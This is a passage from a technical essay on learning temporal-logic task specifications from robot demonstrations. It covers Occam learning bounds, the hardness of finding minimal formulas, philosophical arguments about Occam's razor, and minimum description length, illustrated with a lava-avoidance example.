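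With six traces, twice as many as the person labelled in the lava example, the bound is too high to rule anything out. The sum in step 2 is 1,111,110 × 0.95⁶, or about 817,000, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Ngo's version limits the error to 2.82, which is also above 1, and that limit drops below 1 only at 17 traces and below one half at 34. A smallest formula learned from a handful of traces might still be right, but this theorem gives no reason to think so.

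### Random executions and real demonstrations

The theorem assumes random examples, and people rarely teach tasks that way. Step 1 multiplies probabilities, so it requires independent executions. Moments within one execution can depend on each other in any way, because each example is a whole trace. If a file of 340 traces really contains 34 runs, each recorded ten times, then m is 34 and the limit on the error is about 50 per cent instead of 5.

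The lava sample violates independence more directly, because the person added {l} ∅ {g} in response to a first answer that ignored lava. A well-chosen trace can be more informative than hundreds of random ones, but showing that requires a different kind of argument, about examples that force the learner to give a particular answer.

The theorem also assumes that the formula is used on executions from the same source as the sample. This assumption fails if an engineer learns a formula from human demonstrations and then uses it to train a robot, because the executions now come from the robot. A robot rewarded for satisfying (¬l) U g has no reason to avoid lava after reaching the goal, even if every human demonstrator avoided it.

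If the source of executions changes but no kind of execution becomes more than 20 times as common, a 1 per cent error can grow to at most 20 per cent. The theorem does not limit the error on executions that the old source never produced.

The theorem doesn't require any negative traces, so it holds even for a source that produces only acceptable executions. On such a source the constant "true" has zero error, and a learner that returns it satisfies the guarantee. If 2 per cent of executions are unacceptable, "true" has an error of 2 per cent, which is still within the target when ε is 5 per cent. A single negative trace rules out "true", but not every formula that accepts nearly everything. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is well below the rate of unacceptable executions.

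Collecting equal numbers of positive and negative traces helps, although the guarantee then applies to that balanced mixture. A formula with a 5 per cent error on the mixture could accept up to 10 per cent of the unacceptable executions.

Some learners don't need negative examples. Blumer and colleagues describe one for the concept "medium build", which they define for men as a range of weights and a range of heights. It returns the tightest rectangle around the positive examples, and they prove that it is PAC. But this learner picks the most restrictive hypothesis that fits, while a learner that minimises size tends to return "true" from positive examples alone.

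The guarantee also requires that some formula in the language express the person's rule. No formula of linear temporal logic expresses the well-known requirement "the robot sends a signal at every second moment", with no condition on the moments in between. The learner can still fit any finite sample of it, but no fixed formula size is enough for all samples, so the count used to get 339 no longer applies.

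Labelling mistakes have a similar effect, because the target may then not fit the examples. Sakakibara points out in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the original results depend strongly on perfect labels. If the person mislabels one trace in a hundred at random, the chance that all 339 labels are correct is about 3 per cent.

### What an error rate leaves out

Even if every premise holds, the theorem limits only how often the formula is wrong, not how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose that in one execution in a hundred, the robot reaches the goal but touches lava before or afterwards. F g misclassifies all of these executions, but its error is only 1 per cent. A guarantee of at most 1 per cent error, which would take 1,692 traces, therefore doesn't rule out F g.

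In practice the sample would probably exclude F g. A single such execution is enough to eliminate it, and the chance that 339 traces contain none is about 3 per cent. Suppose instead that the robot reaches the goal safely and then walks onto lava in one execution out of a thousand, and that (¬l) U g classifies every other execution correctly. This formula fits all 339 traces with a probability of 71 per cent. Whenever it fits, the learner can't return the intended formula, because that formula is two nodes longer.

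So recovery fails at least 71 per cent of the time in this example, although the theorem still holds. If the learner returns (¬l) U g, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, one-fiftieth of the 5 per cent the theorem allows. Every error is an execution that the formula accepts even though the robot ends up on lava.

### The cost of finding the smallest formula

The number of traces the theorem requires grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas, but the time to search the formulas by enumeration grows with the number itself. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) examines whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth in search time. It considers all 32 languages that use some subset of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation or U, on finite traces with exactly one proposition true at each moment.

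For a fixed set of propositions, 13 of the 32 languages have a polynomial-time algorithm. These are the ones that contain none of the pairs X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, and G with ∨. For the other 19, the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The problem also becomes NP-complete for the language with only F and ∨ if the number of propositions is not fixed.

The proof for F and ∨ shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a list contains at least one of them. Take the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Each one becomes a positive trace with four moments, in which aᵢ is true at moment i if i is in the set, and b is true otherwise:

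- {1, 2} becomes a₁ a₂ b b.
- {2, 3} becomes b a₂ a₃ b.
- {3, 4} becomes b b a₃ a₄.

The only negative trace is b b b b. The elements 2 and 3 together hit all three sets, so the formula F(a₂ ∨ a₃) fits all four traces. In general, k elements that together hit every set give a formula of size 2k, and any formula of size 2k that fits the traces gives at most k elements that together hit every set. An algorithm that finds the smallest formula would therefore also find the smallest hitting set.

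This particular proof fails if the language has negation, because the three-node formula F ¬b then fits the examples however many sets there are. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) covers richer languages, including those with negation and U. It uses infinite traces and measures a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas. The learning problem is NP-complete whichever two-place operators the language has if a formula can use any number of them, but it is solvable in polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit.

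### Merely short formulas

The theorem applies even if the learner doesn't find the smallest formula. Blumer and colleagues write that it is enough to settle for "simpler rather than simplest hypotheses", and their definition of an Occam algorithm includes factors to allow this. If a learner's output could be three times the size of the target, 18 nodes instead of 6, the guarantee would require 891 traces instead of 339.

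For the language with only X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a fast algorithm with exactly this factor of three. Every formula in that language requires particular propositions to be true at particular moments. The algorithm considers only moments at which all the positive traces agree, and repeatedly picks the moment that rules out the most remaining negative traces. It repeats this process for every possible last moment and keeps the smallest formula.

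An earlier version of their work, from 2021, claimed that no fast algorithm could improve on a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of traces. The new paper withdraws the claim because the old proof showed only that it is hard to minimise how many moments a formula mentions. A formula's size also includes the many X's needed to reach a late moment.

Finding a short formula is harder with F and ∧. If the number of propositions can grow, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula whose length is within a factor noticeably below ln n of the shortest, where n is the number of negative traces. A logarithmic factor would still satisfy the Occam definition, because logarithms grow more slowly than any positive power of m. The textbook chapter uses such a learner for conjunctions of yes-or-no facts, and its output can be longer than the target by a factor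 of about log m.

The theorem allows the output to grow faster with the number of examples, m, but then requires many more examples. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. For a target of 20 bits, about six nodes, this version requires 555 examples if the output is never longer than the target, and about 307,000 if the output can be longer by a factor of √m.

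For the full language, finding even a short formula that fits the examples, not necessarily the smallest, may be infeasible in the worst case. Blumer and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Valiant that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn Boolean formulas, whatever form its hypotheses take. On traces with a single moment, temporal formulas are Boolean formulas, so an efficient Occam algorithm for all temporal formulas, with any number of propositions, would contradict those assumptions.

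The practical tools can still be useful, because the error limit of about 3(k + 1)/m applies to any formula of size k that fits the m examples, however the learner found it. If a fast tool that doesn't guarantee the smallest formula returns a 12-node formula that fits 339 random traces, the formula's error is at most about 11.5 per cent.

### The converse

Blumer and colleagues left open the converse question of whether every efficiently learnable class has an Occam algorithm. In 1990 Board and Pitt proved this for classes closed under exception lists. A class has this property if an efficient algorithm can take any hypothesis and any finite list of examples and produce another hypothesis in the class that gives the opposite answer on exactly those examples. The journal version, *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992), interprets the result as showing that PAC learning and data compression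 are equivalent for many classes.

Temporal formulas over finite traces are closed under exception lists, which means that for any formula and any finite list of traces, there is another formula that classifies exactly those traces differently. A formula can describe a single trace completely by stating which propositions are true at each moment and that no further moment follows. Combining such descriptions with the original formula using ∧, ∨ and ¬ produces the new one.

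Board and Pitt's construction turns a PAC learner into an Occam algorithm in three steps:

1. Use the sample as the source. Whenever the PAC learner asks for a random example, give it one of the m examples at random, and set ε to m^(−1/(k+1)) for a suitable constant k.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is wrong on at most εm of the examples, which is m^(k/(k+1)).
3. Add the examples it gets wrong as exceptions. The new hypothesis fits the whole sample.

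The PAC learner can't write down a hypothesis longer than its running time allows, and with the right k the hypothesis's length also grows no faster than m^(k/(k+1)). Both parts of the output therefore grow more slowly than m, as the definition requires. The output needn't look simple, since it may be a rule followed by a long list of special cases.

Board and Pitt's algorithm takes s and δ as inputs, and its output can get longer as δ gets smaller. This doesn't match the original definition by Blumer and colleagues, which allows the length to depend only on the examples and the target. In *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail (2023) sets out to remove the dependence on δ with a modified algorithm that computes a number y from m and uses it in place of both s and 1/δ.

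The proof then treats y as bounded by the target's size. But y grows with m even for a fixed target, so the argument as written doesn't keep the output shorter than the sample. A simpler change fixes this if the Occam algorithm may use randomness, a possibility that Blumer and colleagues raised when they posed the question. The algorithm can count its own mistakes on the sample, so it can run the PAC learner with δ fixed at one half, try s = 1, 2, 4 and so on with several runs at each value, and stop when the mistakes are few enough. A smaller overall δ then requires more runs, but not a longer output.

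## Whether the theorem is a reason to prefer simple formulas

Writers on machine learning sometimes cite the Occam learning theorem as support for the view that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. For temporal formulas, the argument would run as follows:

1. If a formula comes from a small set that someone fixed in advance, and it fits enough random traces, its error rate is probably low.
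2. Short formulas form a small set.
3. A short formula that fits therefore deserves more trust than a long one that fits.
4. A formula with a low error rate is probably the one the person meant.

If all this held, the shorter of two formulas that fit the examples would be the better guess at the person's task.

The opening claim is correct because it restates the theorem. The claim about short formulas is also correct, since only 20,090 formulas over g and l have six nodes or fewer. But a low error rate is weak evidence that a formula is the rule the person meant, since (¬l) U g can be wrong on only one execution in a thousand and still be a different rule.

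The fact that short formulas are few may not be a reason to trust them more. The bound does give them a tighter limit on error. For a formula that fits 339 random traces, the limit is 4.4 per cent at four nodes and 6.2 per cent at six. But these are upper limits, not estimates. If the person's rule is F g ∧ G ¬l, that formula's error is zero, whatever its limit.

### The counting objection

The limits differ because of a choice to give each four-node formula a larger share of δ, the permitted probability of failure, than each six-node formula. The proof also holds for any other division of δ, as long as it is fixed before the sample is drawn.

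| Division of δ | Limit for (¬l) U g | Limit for F g ∧ G ¬l |
|---|---|---|
| By size | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| By size, but with these two shares exchanged | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Half to F g ∧ G ¬l, the rest by size | 4.6% | 1.1% |

All three rows are valid for 339 traces and 95 per cent confidence. Someone who expects the task to be "reach the goal and avoid lava" could choose the last row and get a much better guarantee for the longer formula.

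In 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem, Judea Pearl noted that his guarantees for sets of simple hypotheses would have been identical for an arbitrary set with equally many hypotheses. He said simplicity's role was "only incidental to the analysis", a remark Sterkenburg (2024) quotes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*.

Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Shalizi lists all rules in a fixed order and keeps only those whose position is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For 339 examples there are 68 such rules. The chance that any of them has an error above 5 per cent and still fits every example is at most 68 × 0.95³³⁹, or about two in a million. If the rules are the temporal formulas over g and l, listed shortest first, the third formula kept has about 2,200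 nodes and the fourth about 700,000. The guarantee is still stronger than the one for formulas with up to six nodes, because there are only 68 candidates.

Pedro Domingos separated two versions of Occam's razor in 1999. The first is to prefer simple hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself, and Neider and Gavran's argument about readability is of this kind. The second is to prefer them because they are likely to make fewer errors on new data. Domingos rejected the second. As Sterkenburg quotes him, the theorem applies if someone picks a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data and "by good fortune" one of them fits. It doesn't specify which small set to pick.

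### "Anti-Occam" learners

Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) turns the counting objection into a theorem. His "Anti-Occam" algorithm considers only the most complex hypotheses, limited to the number of simple hypotheses an Occam algorithm would consider, and it needs the same number of examples. Herrmann concludes that if the original theorem justifies preferring simplicity, his theorem justifies preferring complexity.

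His argument works only if some hypothesis in the restricted set fits the data. In a conference abstract on the same work, Herrmann says that the hypothesis spaces must have "a certain similarity property", and that the argument depends mostly on this unstated assumption. If many hypotheses closely resemble the target, a restricted set can leave out the target and still contain a good substitute.

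Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that "the most complex hypotheses" usually don't exist. For example, there is no longest temporal formula, because putting ¬¬ in front of any formula gives an equivalent one with two more nodes. Keeping only the shortest formula for each meaning still leaves no longest one, because X g, X X g, X X X g and so on all mean different things.

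A learner could avoid this by considering only executions of a fixed length, which allow finitely many tasks. But it would then have to find the shortest version of each formula, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that such problems can be NP-hard. It would also have to make sure its set of tasks contained the target. Suppose the target is known to be long, so the learner considers every task without a short formula. Two propositions give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different traces of ten moments, and therefore 2^1,048,576 possible tasks, nearly all of which need long formulas. The bound for 5 per cent error would then require about 14.5 million examples, more than the number of different traces.

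Shalizi isn't convinced by the first part of this reply. In a later addition to his note, he writes that Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined to him but depend on how one writes the hypotheses down, just as Occam algorithms do.

The more important part of the reply is that a learner that starts at size 1 and keeps raising the limit will eventually reach the target, whatever its size, without anyone having to know the task in advance. The theorem gives the same guarantee for a set of 20,090 formulas with 40 nodes each, none of which has a shorter equivalent, as for the 20,090 formulas with up to six nodes. But the 40-node set cannot contain F g ∧ G ¬l, and perhaps nothing in it fits the examples. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that including the target also answers the charge that Occam algorithms need a similarity assumption, because the algorithms' size limit is never below the size of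 the target.

This is a good reason to search in order of size, but a practical one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could in principle replace length. Length is convenient because the number of formulas grows exponentially with it, so the first sets to search are small.

They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms provide no epistemic justification for Occam's razor, meaning no reason to believe that a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true. In their view, Board and Pitt's converse doesn't provide one either, because it shows that an Occam algorithm exists for many learnable classes, not that it has any advantage over another learner for the same class. They suggest reading the remarks about Occam's razor in the original 1987 paper as "decorative prose", the kind researchers add to make a technical result sound broadly important.

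### No free lunch

However clever a learner is, it needs an assumption about the task. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise, and the lava examples are small enough to show how the simplest version works.

Suppose every execution lasts exactly three moments, as the three labelled ones do. Then there are 64 possible traces, 61 of them unlabelled. If the person's task could be any set of acceptable traces, 2⁶¹ tasks agree with the three labels. Exactly half of these tasks accept any given unlabelled trace. Averaged over these tasks, every learner is right on 30.5 of the 61 unlabelled traces. The formulas (¬l) U g and F g ∧ G ¬l therefore do equally well on average, and no better than tossing a coin.

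Nobody thinks all 2⁶¹ tasks are equally likely, since most are arbitrary lists of traces. But the belief that some are more likely is a belief about which tasks people mean, and the three labels do not support it. Domingos used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against the claim that simpler hypotheses make fewer errors, because for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is.

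Sterkenburg accepts this but thinks it rules out only an absolute justification, one that would hold whatever the world is like. On this view, people can still use learning theory to work out how to proceed from what they already believe.

### Sterkenburg's argument for small classes

Sterkenburg's justification concerns the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses, not of any single one. He measures it by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of traces that the class can label in every possible way. Labelling 15 traces in every way takes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different formulas. There are only 20,090 formulas with up to six nodes, so the VC dimension of that class is at most 14. The class of all temporal formulas has infinite VC dimension, because every labelling of any finite set of traces has a formula that fits it.

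A central result of statistical learning theory is that a learner given enough random examples can be confident of finding nearly the best hypothesis in a class, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. The guarantee requires fewer examples when the dimension is smaller. It also holds when labels are noisy or no hypothesis in the class is perfect.

Sterkenburg calls his argument "means-ends". Anyone who wants the guarantee (the end) has to express their prior knowledge as a class with a low VC dimension (the means), so they should choose as simple a class as their knowledge allows. If simplicity were the only criterion, they would choose a class containing a single formula, which leaves nothing to learn.

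For the lava task, this argument can justify a limit of six nodes if the person is confident that six are enough, but it can't justify returning the four-node formula. Both (¬l) U g and F g ∧ G ¬l are within that limit and fit every label, so the guarantee applies equally to both.

The VC dimension also differs from the length of a description. Sterkenburg gives the example of the curves sin(αx). Specifying one of these curves takes only one number, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension, because there are sets of points of any size that can be split into two groups in every possible way by varying α.

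The guarantee is "model-relative", meaning it compares the returned hypothesis only with the best one in the chosen class. Suppose the person sets a limit of four nodes, and the robot walks onto lava after reaching the goal in a tenth of all executions. If no four-node formula has a lower error than (¬l) U g, the learner can return that formula, be wrong a tenth of the time and still satisfy the guarantee.

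### Trading fit for simplicity

A person often doesn't know in advance how large a class the task requires. In a second paper, which has the same title and the subtitle *Regularization*, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to this case. He defends a rule called structural risk minimisation:

1. Before seeing the examples, divide a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, such as formulas with up to one node, up to two nodes, and so on.
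2. Give each smaller class a penalty that increases with its VC dimension and decreases as the number of examples grows. A class can also carry a weight, and a higher weight lowers its penalty.
3. Return the hypothesis with the lowest sum of sample error and penalty.

Part of the defence is that favouring small formulas can tighten the error bound a lot and loosen it only a little, so a user can reasonably do it without believing that the task is simple. Suppose the candidates are all strings of up to 40 of the ten symbols. If the bound treats them all alike, a formula that fits 339 traces has an error of at most 28.1 per cent. If the user instead divides δ equally among the 40 possible sizes, the limit falls to 6.0 per cent for a six-node formula and rises only to 29.1 per cent for a 40-node one. Sterkenburg, who borrows the term "luckiness" for this idea, finds the same effect with a sequence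 of 100 classes.

An unlucky user can usually tell from the result. For example, if the smallest formula that fits 339 traces has 30 nodes, its error limit is about 27 per cent, with δ divided as in the table above, so the user knows the guarantee is weak. By Sterkenburg's reasoning, a result so late in the sequence also suggests that the sequence suits the task badly. The user might then add operators or propositions and start again.

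But structural risk minimisation can return a formula that doesn't fit all the labels. Suppose that each formula forms its own class, weighted by size as in the first row of the table. With 339 traces and standard constants for the penalty, the rule selects F g over F g ∧ G ¬l as long as F g misclassifies no more than 20 traces. The person may have labelled 20 traces unacceptable because of lava, and the rule would still select F g because it has four fewer nodes.

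Sterkenburg also considers a weaker goal, consistency, which requires only that the error approach the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows without limit. He argues that for some classes a learner cannot reach even this goal without penalising complexity. His argument doesn't carry over to finite traces, because it requires uncountably many possible examples and there are only countably many finite traces. When the possible examples are countable, a learner that memorises the sample and rejects everything else is already consistent. Sterkenburg considers consistency too weak to be of much use.

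Sterkenburg describes his conclusion as methodological. He recommends a way of learning without claiming that the world is simple, and quotes Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy "cannot be true or false, it is 'clever' or 'stupid'". However, the theory doesn't determine how to divide up the class. A user who sorted formulas by a feature other than simplicity would have the same kind of guarantee, with the best limits for the formulas that came first. Sterkenburg says that a formal link to the simplicity of individual hypotheses would be welcome, but that there is none.

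### Changing the language

The order also depends on the language, as the "avoiding" operator showed for the lava task. Kolmogorov complexity is the usual candidate for a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a task is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads a trace and correctly classifies it as "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at what is now called the invariance theorem. It covers universal languages, the ones in which it is possible to write any program. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every task x,

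|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

Here K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the complexities of x in the two languages. The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant c may hardly matter for a program of a million bits, but it is large compared with a temporal formula. At about 3.3 bits per node, a formula of size 2 takes 6.6 bits and a formula of size 10 takes 33.2, a difference of less than 27 bits. The constant is the length of an interpreter, which takes thousands of bits for an ordinary programming language. The theorem guarantees that two tasks keep their order only if their complexities differ by more than 2c, so it does not rule out any reordering of the formulas between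 size 2 and size 10.

Reversing which formula is shorter doesn't require a large constant. A language can encode the intended formula, F g ∧ G ¬l, as the single bit 0 and put a 1 in front of the usual code for every other formula. The intended formula then drops from about 20 bits to 1, and (¬l) U g rises from about 13 bits to 14.

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to temporal logics because they aren't universal. The gap in the lamp example grows with the number of switches, so no constant bounds it.

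Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, 1955) shows the same reversal in ordinary language. Goodman invented the word "grue" for any object that is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds not examined until after t.

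The argument for rejecting "grue" because its definition is longer depends on which words a speaker starts with. If E means "examined before t", an English speaker defines grue as (E ∧ green) ∨ (¬E ∧ blue), which has eight nodes to green's one. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would define green as (E ∧ grue) ∨ (¬E ∧ bleen), also with eight nodes. Each speaker can call the other's word complicated, and the observed emeralds don't settle which of them is right.

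Goodman's own answer was based on past usage. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is what he called better entrenched. Entrenchment depends on the history of a community's language, so counting symbols cannot measure it.

### Solomonoff prediction

A more ambitious defence of simplicity starts from Solomonoff's method of prediction, which combines the predictions of all programs and favours simplicity by giving shorter programs more weight. If some program describes the source of the data, the combined predictions approach the correct ones. Supporters of this defence conclude that favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

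Sterkenburg criticised this argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarise it, he objects that the method contains a hidden inductive assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that a computer program could describe the source. This assumption makes the method succeed. If the true source has weight w, the total error over all predictions is at most proportional to ln(1/w), which is finite for any weight above zero. Someone could move some weight from a short program to a long one, and the predictions would still approach the correct ones.

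The assumption of effectiveness is safe to make when a person labels traces, but it doesn't help choose between formulas. A program can check any temporal formula, so (¬l) U g and F g ∧ G ¬l both satisfy the assumption.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis also report a dilemma that Sven Neth raised in 2023. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, so anyone using them needs an approximation. But the usual reply to the problem of language dependence works only for the exact predictions.

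### Whether people's tasks are short

All these arguments lack the premise that the tasks people choose tend to have short formulas in the learner's language. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, John Norton states the general condition that the length of a description can guide us to the truth only if we choose the language "so that the truths correspond to simple assertions".

The labels can't replace this premise. Suppose the choice of traces did not depend on the task, and two formulas fit all the labels. Both formulas predict the labels perfectly, so the labels give no reason to favour one over the other. For example, if F g ∧ G ¬l was three times as likely as (¬l) U g before the person labelled anything, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

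The premise may be easier to satisfy than it sounds, at least on average. There are 320 formulas with four nodes and 17,408 with six, so if people wanted four-node and six-node tasks equally often, the average four-node formula would be about 54 times as likely as the average six-node one. Something similar must hold for any set of beliefs about tasks, because a total probability of 1 has to be divided among infinitely many long formulas.

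But a particular pair of formulas can differ greatly from the average. The 17,408 six-node formulas include F ¬(l → X g), which requires the robot to be on lava at some moment and not at the goal one step later. Hardly anyone would ask for this, whereas F g ∧ G ¬l, "get there and stay off the lava", is a natural request. If (¬l) U g is about as common as the average four-node formula, then F g ∧ G ¬l has to be more than 54 times as common as the average six-node formula to be the better guess. That seems quite possible, because so many six-node formulas are useless.

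Evidence on this would have to come from people. Researchers could ask a learner's intended users to describe tasks in their own words, before seeing its operators, and then translate the descriptions into formulas to see whether they are short. A more direct test would generate examples for each task, find the shorter formulas that also fit, and check how often people in the study had asked for one of those instead. If they almost never had, the preference for short formulas would be doing harm in the cases where it affects the answer.

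The 555 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected from software and hardware verification are mixed, indirect evidence about whether the formulas people mean are short. Most follow a small number of patterns, but some of those patterns take 13 nodes or more. Benchmarks can't test this if their designers choose short target formulas, because the designers have then already assumed that the intended formulas are short.

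Broader evidence comes from machine learning, where Keinath-Esmail and Louis report that deep neural networks are biased towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. The networks learn simple Boolean functions well but do poorly on the great majority, which are complex. Their success on practical problems therefore suggests that the data people care about have a lot of structure. Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard why the data have this structure as an open question. A task with such structure needn't have a short temporal formula, as measured by the number of nodes.

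A designer can also make the premise more accurate by surveying users and adding operators like "avoiding" for their most common requests.

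## Minimum description length: counting the cost of the examples too

A learner that returns the smallest consistent formula uses the examples only to rule formulas out. It then compares the remaining formulas by size and ignores how well each one accounts for the examples. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the learner instead adds the length of each formula to the length of the examples when encoded using that formula, and picks the formula with the smallest total.

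### Two-part codes

Imagine sending some demonstrations to a colleague who knows the language of temporal formulas but hasn't seen the demonstrations. The message has two parts. The first is a formula φ, and the second is the data D, in a code that takes advantage of φ. The total length in bits is

L(φ) + L(D | φ).

For the lava task, suppose that both people know every trace has three moments. There are 64 such traces, so sending one without any formula takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the colleague already knows that the demonstrations satisfy F g ∧ G ¬l, she can list the seven traces that do, and the sender only has to give a position in that list. This takes log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense as an average when one message covers many traces.)

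With ten symbols to choose from, each node of the formula takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to encode, so six nodes take 19.9 bits. The formula needs no end marker, because in bracket-free notation no formula is the beginning of another. As before, a different language would give different lengths.

### Code lengths as probabilities

Any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another satisfies Kraft's inequality: if each codeword of length L counts as 2^(−L), the sum is at most 1. The numbers 2^(−L) can therefore serve as probabilities, and a code length is minus the logarithm of a probability:

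- L(φ) = −log₂ P(φ), where P(φ) is the prior, the probability of the formula before anyone sees the data.
- L(D | φ) = −log₂ P(D | φ), where P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if φ is the rule.

Adding the two code lengths gives −log₂ [P(φ) · P(D | φ)]. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of φ after seeing the data is P(φ) · P(D | φ) / P(D), and P(D) is the same for every formula, so the formula with the shortest total code is also the most probable given the data.

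For the ten-symbol code, the prior is 10^(−size), so each extra node makes a formula ten times less probable. Before any examples, (¬l) U g is 100 times as probable as F g ∧ G ¬l, and F g is 10,000 times as probable as F g ∧ G ¬l. Someone who doesn't believe those odds can still use the code to learn formulas, but then the total length is not evidence about what the person meant.

### Encoding only the labels

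With labelled examples, the usual choice is to assume that the colleague already has the traces and needs only the labels. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) encodes class labels this way, and so do Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*. In Zhu and Srebro's version, a formula that misclassifies k of the m examples needs

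log₂ (m choose k)

bits to specify which k labels to flip. A consistent formula has k = 0 and needs no bits at all. Every consistent formula therefore encodes the data equally well, and the shortest total among them belongs to the smallest.

In Bayesian terms, the smallest consistent formula is the most probable one under two assumptions. The first is that each extra node makes a task less probable by a fixed factor. The second is that the likelihood is 1 for every consistent formula and 0 for every other, which means that the labels are never wrong and that the person's choice of traces to label gives no further information about the task.

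Without the rule that inconsistent formulas have likelihood 0, the two-part code can select a very different formula. On the three labelled lava examples, it selects g, "at the goal at the first moment", which rejects all three traces, including the one the person liked. The formula takes 3.3 bits and recording its one error takes log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits, for a total of 4.9, compared with 13.3 for (¬l) U g. Three yes-or-no labels contain only three bits, which is less than one node takes, so adding nodes to fit the labels cannot shorten the total.

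With more examples the result is less absurd. For 339 traces, F g with one misclassified trace takes 15.0 bits, fewer than the 19.9 for the intended formula. With two misclassified traces it takes 22.4 bits, so the intended formula is chosen. This method therefore allows far fewer mistakes than structural risk minimisation, which allowed 20 in the same comparison. Fahim and colleagues set a fixed tolerance for errors and then minimise size, whereas here each additional exception adds to the description length.

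Zhu and Srebro multiply the formula's length by a weight λ and study what happens as λ changes. The standard code has λ = 1, and the smallest consistent formula is the limit as λ goes to 0. Suppose the best rule disagrees with 10 per cent of labels, for instance because the person makes mistakes. For the worst combination of language and source, the learner's error behaves as follows as the sample grows:

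- With λ = 1, it can settle as high as 28 per cent.
- As λ goes to 0, it can settle arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.
- If λ grows in proportion to √m, it falls to the 10 per cent of the best rule.

These are worst cases. Zhu and Srebro cite an earlier result by Manoj and Srebro that measures a hypothesis's length by the shortest program that computes it. Under that measure, the limit is a milder 28 per cent, even for a learner that fits every label. But the smallest consistent formula is clearly a poor choice when labels may be wrong, because the learner will add as many nodes as it takes to fit each mistake.

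### Learning from demonstrations alone

People who teach a robot by demonstration often supply only acceptable executions. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that negative examples can be unrealistic to collect, because observing one might mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. Someone with access only to a finished system also lacks negative examples, because they can record only what the system does.

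With only positive examples, size alone selects the tautology "true", and encoding the labels doesn't help, because "true" already predicts all of them.

Encoding the traces as well as the formula changes this. Suppose the source draws each demonstration uniformly at random from the length-3 traces that the person accepts. If a formula accepts c of the 64 traces, a demonstration has probability 1/c under that formula and takes log₂ c bits. A formula that accepts all 64 therefore saves no bits on the data, and each demonstration takes fewer bits as the formula becomes more restrictive.

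| Formula | Nodes | Bits for formula | Traces accepted | Bits per demonstration | Total after 3 | Total after 5 | Total after 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F g | 2 | 6.6 | 56 | 5.81 | 24.1 | 35.7 | 308.6 |
| G ¬l | 3 | 10.0 | 8 | 3.00 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 166.0 |
| (¬l) U g | 4 | 13.3 | 42 | 5.39 | 29.5 | 40.2 | 293.7 |
| F g ∧ G ¬l | 6 | 19.9 | 7 | 2.81 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 165.9 |

The intended formula becomes more probable than (¬l) U g after three demonstrations and more probable than F g after five. It starts out 100 times less probable than (¬l) U g, but each demonstration is 42/7 = 6 times as probable under the intended formula, and 6³ is the first power of 6 above 100. It starts out 10,000 times less probable than F g and gains a factor of 8 with each demonstration, and 8⁵ is the first power of 8 above 10,000.

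Adding the constant "true" as an eleventh symbol raises the code length of each node to 3.46 bits. The intended formula then also has a shorter total than "true" from the sixth demonstration on.

This improves on counting nodes. Even without negative examples, the data term rejects the formula that the smallest-formula learner chose from three labelled examples, because it treats the absence of lava as evidence. If the rule were (¬l) U g, most demonstrations would include lava at or after the first visit to the goal, so three demonstrations without any lava begin to cast doubt on that rule.

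### Why the goal takes 52 demonstrations

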